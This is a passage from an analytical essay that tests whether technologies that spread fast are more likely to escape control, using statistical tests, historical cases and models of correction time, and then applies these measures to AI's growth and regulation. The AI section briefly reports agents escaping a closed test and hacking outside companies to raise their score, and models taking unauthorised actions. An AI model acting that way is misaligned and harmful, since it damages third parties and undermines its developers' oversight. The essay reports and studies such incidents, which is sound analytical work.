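With so few cases, though, chance alone could easily produce 0.36. If speed had nothing to do with failure, the standard error of the AUC for *m* failures and *n* non-failures would be

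√[(*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)] = √(15 / 588) ≈ 0.16.

About 95% of results would then fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5, or between 0.19 and 0.81. The test could therefore detect only a very strong relationship. If the true AUC were 0.65, high enough to be useful as an early warning, the test would miss the relationship about 85% of the time with a sample this small.

A rank correlation uses the full severity scores instead of just separating failures from non-failures. It runs from −1 to 1, and here it would be strongly negative if short durations went with severe harm. Spearman's correlation, with tied cases sharing a rank, is 0.05, which is practically zero. It would have to be above about 0.54 or below about −0.54 to be distinguishable from chance.

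The two-by-two test gives a similar answer. Of the seven technologies that took less than the median of 16 years to spread, two failed (29%), compared with five of the seven that took longer (71%). A split at least this unfavourable to the forecast would happen by chance about 14% of the time. Dividing the set at 27.5 years, the median in Greene and colleagues' data, changes the rates to four in nine (44%) and three in five (60%), because radio and CFCs, two failures that each took 18 years, move into the faster group.

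The pacing problem also implies that fast failures will be overruns, but the two fastest failures in the table, leaded petrol and cars, were both cases of neglect. Speed may well predict overruns better than it predicts failures in general, though two or three cases are too few to establish a pattern. The two clear overruns, CFCs and thalidomide, took 18 years and about two years to spread, and comparing them with the seven non-failures gives an AUC of 0.64. Adding PFAS as a third overrun lowers this to 0.52, while adding chlorine instead raises it to 0.76.

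### Changing the disputed scores

Several of the scores are debatable. For example, CFCs could count as a success because a treaty stopped their production and the ozone layer is recovering. The table shows how much each scoring choice affects the result.

| Change | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Telegraph scores 3, for its part in the First World War | 0.25 |
| Radio scores 1, leaving out propaganda | 0.38 |
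| Social media scores 2 | 0.44 |
| CFCs count as a non-failure | 0.38 |
| Penicillin scores 3, for resistant bacteria | 0.49 |
| Cars have a duration of 74 years, based on household ownership | 0.29 |
| Chlorine, thalidomide and PFAS added as failures | 0.48 |

The telegraph, radio, social media and CFCs can each take either of two scores, which makes 16 combinations. The AUC ranges from 0.25 to 0.48 across them, always below the 0.5 expected by chance. The rank correlation is just as sensitive to single cases, and rises from 0.05 to 0.28 if the telegraph scores 3.

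Someone determined to support the forecast could leave the telegraph at 0, count radio and CFCs as non-failures, and count social media, penicillin and mobile phones as failures. The result would be 0.63. Adding chlorine, thalidomide and PFAS raises it to 0.67, but a result from a set of that size would need to be about 0.80 to be distinguishable from chance.

### Comparing technologies of the same era

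The four most recent technologies in the table, catalytic converters, mobile phones, high-frequency trading and social media, all spread fast and count as non-failures. They may have done less harm because they are recent rather than because they spread fast. A fairer comparison pairs each failure only with non-failures from the same era, dating each technology by when it passed a tenth of its eventual spread.

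| Era | Failures | Non-failures | Pairs in which the failure was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | Railways | Telegraph | 0.5 of 1 |
| 1900 to 1960 | Cars, cigarettes, leaded petrol, radio, asbestos, CFCs | Landline telephones, penicillin | 6 of 12 |
| Since 1970 | None | Catalytic converters, mobile phones, high-frequency trading, social media | No pairs |

The AUC is now 6.5 / 13, or 0.5. The apparent advantage of fast technologies has disappeared, which suggests that it came from comparing different periods. But the new result is even less certain than the old one, with a standard error of about 0.23. In the middle period, the result depends entirely on two non-failures, the landline and penicillin, because all six failures spread faster than the landline and more slowly than penicillin. Treating social media as a failure adds three pairs and raises the AUC to 0.53.

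### Why the test could be wrong

Pairing technologies by era does not remove every difference between old and new ones, because slow harm from recent technologies may still be hidden. If social media and mobile phones both turn out to be failures, the AUC for all 14 technologies will rise from 0.36 to 0.44.

People also tolerate less harm than they used to. The severity score uses fixed thresholds, so a thousand deaths count the same in 1870 as in 2020, but governments now often step in before a product has killed that many. A fast-spreading modern technology may therefore score low because its regulators were stricter. But researchers now also look for harm more thoroughly and can attribute more of it to specific causes, which raises recent scores.

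Regulation can also change how fast a technology spreads, as American drug law did with thalidomide. Greene and colleagues note that rules can slow technologies whose growth threatens other goals. If governments hold back the most dangerous technologies, the ones that still spread fast will look safe, even if fast spread without regulation is very dangerous. Comparing different countries' rules for the same technology would help with this problem, but most of the 14 technologies have records from only one country.

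The 14 cases are also not fully independent. Railways and the telegraph share a growth duration because they grew together, and leaded petrol and catalytic converters both depended on cars. The cases therefore provide less evidence than the standard error implies.

Finally, the technologies, measures and scores were chosen after the outcomes were known. Even fixed scoring rules leave room for judgment, such as whether to count radio's role in the Rwandan genocide, or whether to measure the spread of cars by how fast they replaced horses or how fast households bought them. The second decision alone moves the AUC from 0.36 to 0.29. Knowing the outcomes could bias such decisions in either direction without anyone noticing.

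### A better study

A proper study would draw technologies at random from a list that somebody compiled for another purpose. At least three exist:

- Nemet, Greene and colleagues (2023) published the *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset*. Greene and colleagues used an expanded version with 5,990 national series on 130 technologies.
- Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *The CHAT Dataset*, cover more than 100 technologies in over 150 countries since 1800.
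- Tankwa (2025), in *Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)*, covers 292 territories.

These lists leave out some of the most important cases. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that theirs favours commercially successful technologies, because those have public records. They also dropped any curve with a steepness above 1, which excludes growth durations under about 4.4 years. That cutoff would have excluded thalidomide and chlorine gas. Only 45 of the 1,750 curves they kept describe chemicals and industrial processes, the group that includes several of the worst failures. To fill these gaps, a researcher would need to add random samples from registers of drugs and chemicals, including products that companies withdrew early.

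One team should then measure growth durations, all in the same country where possible, because Grubler found that countries that adopt a technology late tend to adopt it faster. A second team should score each technology's harm without seeing those durations. The scorers will still recognize technologies such as asbestos, but their files can leave out sales and adoption figures. At least two people should score each technology independently, so that the study can report how often they disagree.

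The scorers should also count harm over the same period for every technology, such as the first forty years after it reaches a tenth of its eventual spread, so that older technologies don't score higher just because they have had longer to do damage. But this would leave out much of the harm from cigarettes and asbestos, so the study should repeat the calculation with a longer period for the older technologies.

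The sample would have to be much larger than 14. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.65, a study would need about 116 technologies if half of them were failures. A random sample would probably contain a smaller share of failures. If only a fifth failed, the study would need about 180 technologies, more than the 112 for which Greene and colleagues had good curves. Adding countries would not make up the shortfall, because the spread of cars in France and the spread of cars in Italy are not independent tests of whether fast technologies are dangerous.

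## Speed compared with the time needed to correct a mistake

How long a technology took to grow did not alone separate the failures from the rest, and most theories about the speed of technology give no reason to expect it to. In these theories, a technology is dangerous when it spreads faster than people can learn about it, adapt to it or stop it, so even a slow technology can be dangerous if people respond more slowly still.

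### Waiting to learn

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024), two economists model industries that can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the model, an industry should switch once

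yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss,

where *μ* is the probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, *η* is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and the loss covers all later years. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which *μ* starts at 20%, *λ* is 5% and *η* is 50%, so the expected yearly cost of switching is 0.5% of the loss. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8% and the cost to about 0.2%. Industries should therefore switch gradually, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage. If they could always switch back, *η* would be zero, and they should all switch as soon as the new technology was better.

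In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage constant in their *Online Appendix* (2024), faster improvement favours more adoption. They also assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology. That assumption did not hold for CFCs, because 25 years of small-scale use taught people nothing about their effect on ozone.

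*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning about a technology by using it as well as by waiting. Use reveals problems but risks spreading a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits. Both kinds of learning occurred with thalidomide: American regulators could learn by waiting only because West Germans were taking the drug.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm decides how fast to expand a technology, and it either gains more than society does from success or loses less from failure. The firm may also know things that the regulator does not. They prove that the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping the technology's growth in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The cap stops the firm from growing faster than is good for society, and if the firm chooses to grow more slowly than the cap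 allows, society has at least as much reason to be cautious as the firm does. Under their assumptions, this is also the only rule with that guarantee that a regulator would never want to abandon partway through. The proof doesn't establish how high the cap should be, and it assumes that the regulator can measure growth and enforce a limit, which the railway inspectors and the US Public Health Service of 1925 had no power to do.

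### Limited capacity to adapt

Speed can do harm even if everyone knows what is coming. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati 2026) compares scenarios in which artificial intelligence eventually takes over 35% of work tasks and only the timing varies. Displaced workers have to retrain, but instructors and training places are limited. When too many workers need retraining at once, they wait longer, and some leave the labour force permanently, for example by retiring or claiming disability benefits.

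Adoption follows a logistic curve, so its speed is the same growth duration used for railways and radio.

| Growth duration | Retraining capacity, share of workforce a year | Displaced workers who leave work for good |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6 years | 2.6% | 8.0% |
| 4.4 years | 2.6% | 26.0% |
| 14.6 years | 1.3% | 24.4% |
| 4.4 years | 1.3% | 45.3% |

A slow transition with half the retraining capacity does almost as much harm as a transition that is 70% shorter with full capacity. At full capacity, the shorter transition makes up for its harm only if the technology raises productivity by at least 7.2%, or by at least 12.0% if the time of people who have stopped working is given no value.

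These figures are less precise than they look. Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to produce the 8.0%, a figure from an American survey of displaced workers, and tried a range of retraining capacities because nobody has measured the real one. The 7.2% threshold becomes 3.8% if AI eventually takes over 25% of tasks and 9.9% if it takes over 45%. The general point is more reliable than the numbers, because any service with a fixed capacity has the same problem when demand comes all at once.

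### Systems that cannot keep up

Climate scientists and ecologists study a similar problem called rate-induced tipping. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) explains that a system can collapse because conditions change too quickly, even if it could have survived the same change at a slower pace. A forest can follow a slowly shifting climate by seeding new ground, but it may die out if the climate shifts faster than its seeds spread.

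In the simplest version, a system moves towards a safe state at a rate *k* times its distance from it, while the safe state itself moves away at speed *r*. The system then trails behind by a distance of *r* / *k*. If it can recover only from within a distance *w*, it collapses when

*r* > *k* × *w*.

The danger depends on how *r* compares with the system's ability to recover. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) makes the same comparison between recovery and drift, and notes that a system can tip even if it would be stable under every set of conditions it passes through. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), a simple system has one critical rate of change, but a chaotic one has only a range of tipping probabilities. A society is more like a chaotic system, and nobody has measured its *k* or its *w*. The theory therefore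 supports comparing speed with recovery, but it doesn't give a rate at which change becomes dangerous.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow one another quickly, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Nuclear power stations are tightly coupled, unlike universities, where most mistakes can be corrected days later. Perrow expected serious accidents in systems that are both tightly coupled and too complex for their operators to understand, however careful those operators are. Electronic trading in 2010 fits this description well. The Chicago exchange's five-second pause worked by adding slack.

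### The case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about catastrophes that could end civilisation. They first assume that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If one stage of development carries a risk of 0.5% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, if people take 20 years to pass through it, and about 4.9% if they take 10. Staying at that stage for ever would make catastrophe eventually certain. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer societies can give up more for safety.

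The result changes if the risk comes from each new step instead. Suppose that the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *z*. Doubling the speed halves the time spent on each step, so the risk per step changes by a factor of

2^*z* / 2 = 2^(*z* − 1).

Going faster is safer if *z* is below 1, makes no difference to safety if *z* is exactly 1, and is more dangerous if *z* is above 1. A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), concludes that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high.

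The two sides differ mainly over whether safety improves as technology advances or as time passes. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example that goes against their own conclusion. In this example, safety measures improve at a fixed pace regardless of technology. Civilisation's chance of surviving for ever is about 14% if technology grows with the square root of time, and zero if it grows with time to the power of 1.5. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that learning depends on the passage of time, which is why delay helps in their model.

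Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, argues that slowing development helps only if people use the extra time to make the technology safer. Otherwise, each step is just as risky, and people are exposed for months longer to whatever is already in use. Gan's model is about AI, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research makes AI safer.

The historical cases partly support each side. Mesothelioma takes decades to appear however fast asbestos sells, and legislatures do not meet more often because a product is popular. But few laboratories could measure small amounts of lead before the late 1960s, and faster scientific progress might have given them the instruments sooner. Correction seems to have depended more on the passage of time than on the pace of science, since the longest delays came from diseases that develop slowly and governments that were unwilling to act.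 None of these cases threatened civilisation, though, so they are weak evidence about the risks Trammell and Aschenbrenner had in mind.

### Counting the doublings

A simple formula combines the two speeds. Exposure here means the number of people, tonnes or trades through which a technology can do harm. If it doubles every *d* years and correction takes *L* years, then by the time control arrives, exposure has multiplied by

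2^(*L* / *d*).

Shortening the correction time by one doubling time therefore halves the exposure. Early on a logistic curve, the doubling time is the growth duration divided by 6.34, because ln 81 / ln 2 ≈ 6.34. Unlike the growth duration, the doubling time can be measured while a technology is still spreading, without guessing where growth will stop.

| Case | Doubling time | Correction time | Doublings | Multiple by the formula | Can the harm be undone? |
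|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, West Germany | 3.8 months | 49 months | 13 | About 8,000 | No |
| CFCs | 2.8 years | 39 years | 14 | Over 10,000 | Only over many decades |
| Flash Crash | About 1 minute | Under 1 second | Under 0.02 | 1.01 | Mostly |
| Facebook in Myanmar | 1.3 years | 5 years | 4 | About 14 | No |

For thalidomide, the correction time runs from the first sale to the withdrawal. For CFCs, it runs from 1950, when mass production was under way, to 1989, when the Montreal Protocol took effect. Thalidomide spread about nine times as fast as CFCs, but CFCs took more than nine times as long to correct. Both correction times therefore equaled 13 or 14 doubling times, although a test of diffusion speed alone would give very different results for the two.

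Neither product really grew several thousandfold, because both ran out of customers first. If a technology starts at a share *f* of its final level and goes through *n* doubling times, the true multiple is

2^*n* / (1 + *f* × (2^*n* − 1)),

which can't exceed 1 / *f*. CFC output in 1950 was about 5% of its peak, so it could grow only 20-fold. A very high result from the simple formula means that control arrived after the growth was over.

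In the Flash Crash, the price of the main futures contract was falling by about 1% a minute at first and about 7% a minute three minutes later, so the rate of decline doubled roughly once a minute. The exchange's computers paused trading on the contract in a fraction of a second. If an official had taken ten minutes to order the same pause, the rate would have had time to double ten times, a thousandfold increase, although prices would have hit bottom long before that. Regulators also had to write new rules for individual shares, which took about six weeks. High-frequency trading, which was doubling about every 45 weeks, would have grown by only about 10% in that time.

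In Myanmar, about half a million people were online in 2011, and roughly 19 million used Facebook in 2018. Facebook received a clear warning in November 2013 and had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of 2018. If it had hired them within six months of the warning, the number of users would have grown by about 30% before they were hired, instead of 14-fold.

The formula also needs to allow for repair. If people can undo a share *u* of the harm, the lasting harm is proportional to

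(1 − *u*) × 2^(*L* / *d*).

Undoing 90% of the harm reduces it as much as correcting the mistake 3.3 doubling times sooner, because 2^3.3 is about 10. That is about a year sooner for a product that spreads like thalidomide, and more than nine years sooner for one that spreads like CFCs.

### Testing correction time against the cases

Eight of the failures have dates clear enough to compare correction time with growth duration, and correction took longer in all eight. It took about five times as long as growth for leaded petrol and cars, and about twice as long for thalidomide, CFCs and PFAS. It took only slightly longer for cigarettes, asbestos and railways, which had grown slowly. Radio grew for 18 years, but order returned to it in under eight months. Social media fits the pattern less well. Australia's age limit came 20 years after 2005, which is twice social media's growth duration, but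 social media is not a failure on the lower score.

The result for speed compared with correction time looks far better than the result for speed alone, but much of it is circular. Nobody knows a correction time until the correction has happened. A technology also counts as a failure partly because its harm continued for a long time, so a long correction time is nearly the same thing as failure. Some technologies, such as the landline telephone, have no correction time because they did too little harm to need correcting.

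Neglect makes the problem worse by lengthening the correction time. British railways had block signalling by 1856, but Parliament waited another 33 years to act. Ending the correction time five years after both the danger and a workable remedy were known, as in the rule for dating failures, removes that unnecessary delay. The correction time is then about seven years for leaded petrol and 32 years for railways, shorter than their growth durations of ten and 55 years. Britain could have controlled asbestos by 1936, a year before world output reached a tenth of its peak. Governments failed to control these three technologies even though each spread slowly enough for them to do so.

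For thalidomide and CFCs, the time needed to correct the mistake was still much longer than the period of growth. The formula therefore works well for failures in which a technology spread faster than people could correct it, but it doesn't distinguish them from failures in which people had time to act and didn't.

### What people could have measured beforehand

Some causes of a long correction time may be visible before any harm happens. The table shows how well four of these early signs distinguish failures from non-failures among 17 technologies: the 14 used to test growth duration, plus chlorine, thalidomide and PFAS. The AUC for a yes-or-no sign is 0.5 when the sign is equally common in both groups. The last column includes only what people knew, or had good reason to fear, as the technology began to spread.

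| Warning sign | Failures with the sign (of 10) | Non-failures with the sign (of 7) | AUC with hindsight | AUC on knowledge at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm takes more than a year to appear | 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Harm includes death, permanent injury or lasting damage to nature | 10 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| The technology is tightly coupled | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| No regulator can stop its sale or use | 9 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

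Growth duration has an AUC of 0.48 on the same 17 technologies.

Latency, the delay before harm appears, seems useful for predicting failures only in hindsight. Leaded petrol and asbestos were the only failures whose slow harm people could have expected at the start. Nobody had yet linked CFCs to ozone or cigarettes to lung cancer. People did fear slow harm from penicillin and mobile phones, neither of which failed. A regulator who relied on expected latency would have worried slightly more often about products that did not fail than about those that did.

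Irreversibility scores highest of the warning signs when judged with hindsight, but the severity score counts mostly deaths and lasting damage, so a technology that can cause neither will rarely qualify as a failure. Irreversibility is little better than a guess when judged on what people knew at the time. For example, buyers in the 1950s thought thalidomide and CFCs were unusually safe. Irreversibility is more useful for deciding how cautious to be once a danger is suspected, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

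Tight coupling hardly distinguishes the technologies that escaped control from those that didn't, because few of them are the kind of system Perrow studied. The two clearest examples, railways and high-frequency trading, had different results. Trains often could not stop in time, and Parliament waited decades to require better brakes, while the Chicago exchange already had an automatic stop in place when the crash happened. For such systems, already having a way to stop seems to matter more than how tightly coupled they are.

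The lack of a regulator able to stop sales or use is the best predictor that relies only on knowledge available at the time. Anyone could have checked it by reading the law. Radio in Rwanda was the only failure with such a regulator, and the authorities backed the station. If regulators made no difference, a split at least this favourable to them would happen by chance about 6% of the time. But three of the four non-failures with such a regulator spread after 1970, and none of the technologies in the set that spread that late failed, so other changes since then could explain the result. The contrast between West Germany and the United States over thalidomide is better evidence that regulators matter, though the American regulator would probably have approved CFCs.

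These classifications involve judgement, and someone who did not know the outcomes might make some of them differently. They are good enough to show how much a sign's score falls when hindsight is removed, but not to rank signs with similar scores.

A government can still estimate part of the correction time in advance from its own record. The European Union's chemicals agency took more than three years to evaluate the restriction on PFAS that five national authorities proposed in January 2023. If sales of a new chemical doubled every year, they would grow more than eightfold during an evaluation of that length. Total growth before the mistake was corrected could be much higher, because this estimate leaves out the years before anyone notices the harm and any delay after the evaluation.

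## Artificial intelligence on the same measures

Nobody can yet give artificial intelligence a severity score, because it is still spreading and the worst fears about it concern models that do not exist. But people can measure its growth so far and some of the delays a government or company would face in correcting a mistake.

### Many users, few hours

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 100 million weekly users a year later and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion for September 2026, which may include users of its other products. The number of users doubled about every eight months up to October 2025, but at the following year's pace, doubling would take about 20 months. CTV News reports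 that OpenAI passed a billion users later than it had hoped, as competition increased.

A logistic curve through those three figures levels off at about 1.4 billion users and has a growth duration of about three years. If the ceiling is 3 billion, the past year's growth implies a duration of about seven years. Either way, ChatGPT is spreading faster than Facebook did and about as fast as TikTok.

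American surveys suggest a slightly longer growth duration. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, from the same researchers, puts the share at 60.8% in August 2026. If 75% to 90% of people eventually use it, the growth duration is roughly six to nine years. Estimates of current use vary between surveys. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, while a Pew survey found that 49% use chatbots, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

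The 2024 study found that generative AI was spreading at work as fast as the personal computer had. The tracker now shows that it reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the personal computer took. This comparison is approximate because 44% is above the tracker's figure for August. Use also looks much smaller when measured in hours than in number of people.

| Generative AI in the United States, August 2026 | Share |
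|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use it | 60.8% |
| Workers who use it for work | 40.5% |
| Work hours spent using it | 5.3% |
| Work hours it saves | 2.1% |

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers about the main tasks of their occupations and called adoption "widespread but shallow". In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of the workers used generative AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They similarly found that 69% of firms used AI, but that nine in ten executives had seen no effect on jobs or productivity over three years.

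The difference between users and hours matters for Levy Yeyati's retraining model, in which the harm depends on how fast AI takes over work, not on how many people have tried it. By number of users, AI has spread about as fast as leaded petrol, social media and penicillin. Only one of those three was a clear failure, so the comparison gives little reason for alarm or comfort.

### How fast the models improve

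METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their improvement by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or about sevenfold a year. The number of ChatGPT users grew by only half in the year to September 2026.

The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, changing how the calculation treats failed human attempts and uncertain timings. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a plausible error in the human times could make every task length too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),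 adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Benchmarks may also overstate the models' abilities, because many contain tasks that a computer can mark. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark projections with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and found that the projected task lengths were 33 and 41 times longer than the real ones. Part of that gap comes from the projections rather than from METR's measurements.

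High-frequency trading scored only 1, even though execution times on the New York Stock Exchange halved roughly every six months for seven years. Trades got faster but remained the same kind of activity, whereas an AI model that can work alone for longer can do new kinds of damage.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing better models from developing useful products, and both from the slow work of fitting those products into organisations. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and reorganised work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing the adoption of AI with that of personal computers, because a computer cost far more than access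 to a chatbot and counting users ignores how much each person uses the technology.

The low share of work hours supports them, as does Bick and colleagues' suggestion that responsibility and liability may limit the use of AI in work involving care or safety. But even a normal technology can escape control. All 14 technologies in the test of growth duration were normal in this sense, and seven failed.

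The argument is weaker for harm that doesn't depend on wide use, because slow institutions can delay a product's adoption without making its development safer. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a closed test and hacked at least two outside companies to get a better score. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give AI important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work, but these agents did harm while they were still being tested.

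### Seeing and undoing the harm

Some harms from AI would appear much sooner than others. A break-in leaves traces that the victim can find, and OpenAI responded by stopping training for two weeks (Kahn 2026). In this respect the incident resembles the Flash Crash. AI's effects on skills and friendships are more like the disputed effects of social media. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39% of users said they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers, but self-reports cannot show whether people now think less well.

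Some evidence may stay inside companies, as it did with PFAS. METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but the published study was heavily redacted, according to Newsroom America. The comparison with PFAS is only partial, because Anthropic let outside researchers in, and both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by their AI agents.

How far people can undo the harm depends on who holds the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, much as an exchange can halt trading. Nobody can recall a model after strangers have downloaded or stolen its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody can recall CFCs from the atmosphere either, but anyone can also copy released weights almost for free.

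### Who can stop a release, and how soon

The best warning sign available in advance was that no regulator could stop a technology's sale or use. Nine of the 12 technologies with this sign escaped control, compared with one of the five without it. The cases were hand-picked, so these rates do not give a probability for AI.

AI falls between the two groups. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make companies restrict or withdraw general-purpose models. No US statute gives an agency general power to approve or block them, so US officials have relied on export controls and voluntary agreements. Neither banning sales nor requiring a licence to sell would have prevented the July break-ins, because OpenAI was still testing the agents internally.

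Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to close this gap. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators with access like that of employees. The law would also let the government block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. The investor David Sacks had earlier accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

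Laws take time even when legislators want them. The table compares three such delays with the 131-day doubling time for task length and the recent 20-month doubling time for ChatGPT's users.

| Law | Delay | Doublings of task length | Doublings of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's transparency law, from bill to force | 12 months | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Draft US SAFE AI Act, before most measures would start | 18 months | 4.2 | 0.9 |
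| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement against general-purpose models | 5.3 years | 15 | 3 |

The SAFE AI Act figure comes from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) and excludes the time Congress would need to pass the bill. California's law came almost as quickly as the American radio law of 1927, but it mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. The EU took slightly longer than the five years allowed under the dating rule. ChatGPT appeared about a year and a half after the EU law was proposed, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models.

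These laws therefore look reasonably quick compared with the spread of AI but slow compared with its improvement. However, danger does not necessarily double when task length does, and nobody has measured how the two are related.

### Proposals to slow down

Many of the people who say AI is moving too fast are building it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. General warnings about speed had a poor record in the earlier cases. The July break-ins make the warning about uncontrolled agents more specific and show the danger on a small scale, as the deaths at Bayway did for leaded petrol. Fears of much more capable systems still rest on theory and experiments, as the warning about CFCs did in 1974.

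In 2026 companies began to slow some of their own work. Anthropic paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In November it announced a further delay of at least six weeks, until January, in training its next model. No incident had prompted this delay. Amodei said Anthropic wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

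The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay.

Both descriptions can be right, because a six-week delay may use up much of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when dangerous models arrive. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to make the weights harder to steal.

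Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and that an agency be able to lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that matches the best human AI researchers by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's experiment with a 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout. Waiting has more effect than a single training delay because it slows each generation's contribution to the next. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty ranges, and they generously assume that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

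An adjustable wait is similar to the growth cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. They add that their result still holds when slower growth gives people time to develop remedies. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the US government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are large. Their disagreement depends largely on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

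A voluntary pause has two rough precedents. The makers of leaded petrol suspended sales in 1925 and resumed them the next year with little changed. The biologists who met at Asilomar agreed on precautions before resuming their work, but they were not competing for customers.

### Where the comparisons break down

None of the earlier technologies did much of the research that improved it. AI may already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to the METR study that Newsroom America describes. If so, a doubling time measured today could soon be out of date. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

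131 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 days.

Under the formula, task length would double about three times in the first year, between four and five times in the second and more than nine times in the third. At a constant pace, it would double fewer than three times every year. The formula cannot hold for long, because it implies unlimited growth within 1,310 days. Shortages of chips, slow experiments or the models' weak judgement could end the acceleration much earlier. But if the acceleration lasted two years, a correction time of one year might be short enough now and too long by then.

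AI could also shorten the correction time. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or misuse. They might also help with older kinds of harm. Software that compared prescriptions with birth records might have linked thalidomide to birth defects sooner than doctors did, four years after the drug went on sale. Software could not have shortened the delay before mesothelioma appeared, and better detection would have done little for railway workers, since inspectors already knew how to prevent many of their deaths. Faster detection is more useful against overrun than against neglect.

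AI has a provisional growth duration of about three to nine years, depending on who is counted and where growth stops. Contemporaries have warned about its speed, mostly about how fast it is improving. It has no failure type or severity score yet.
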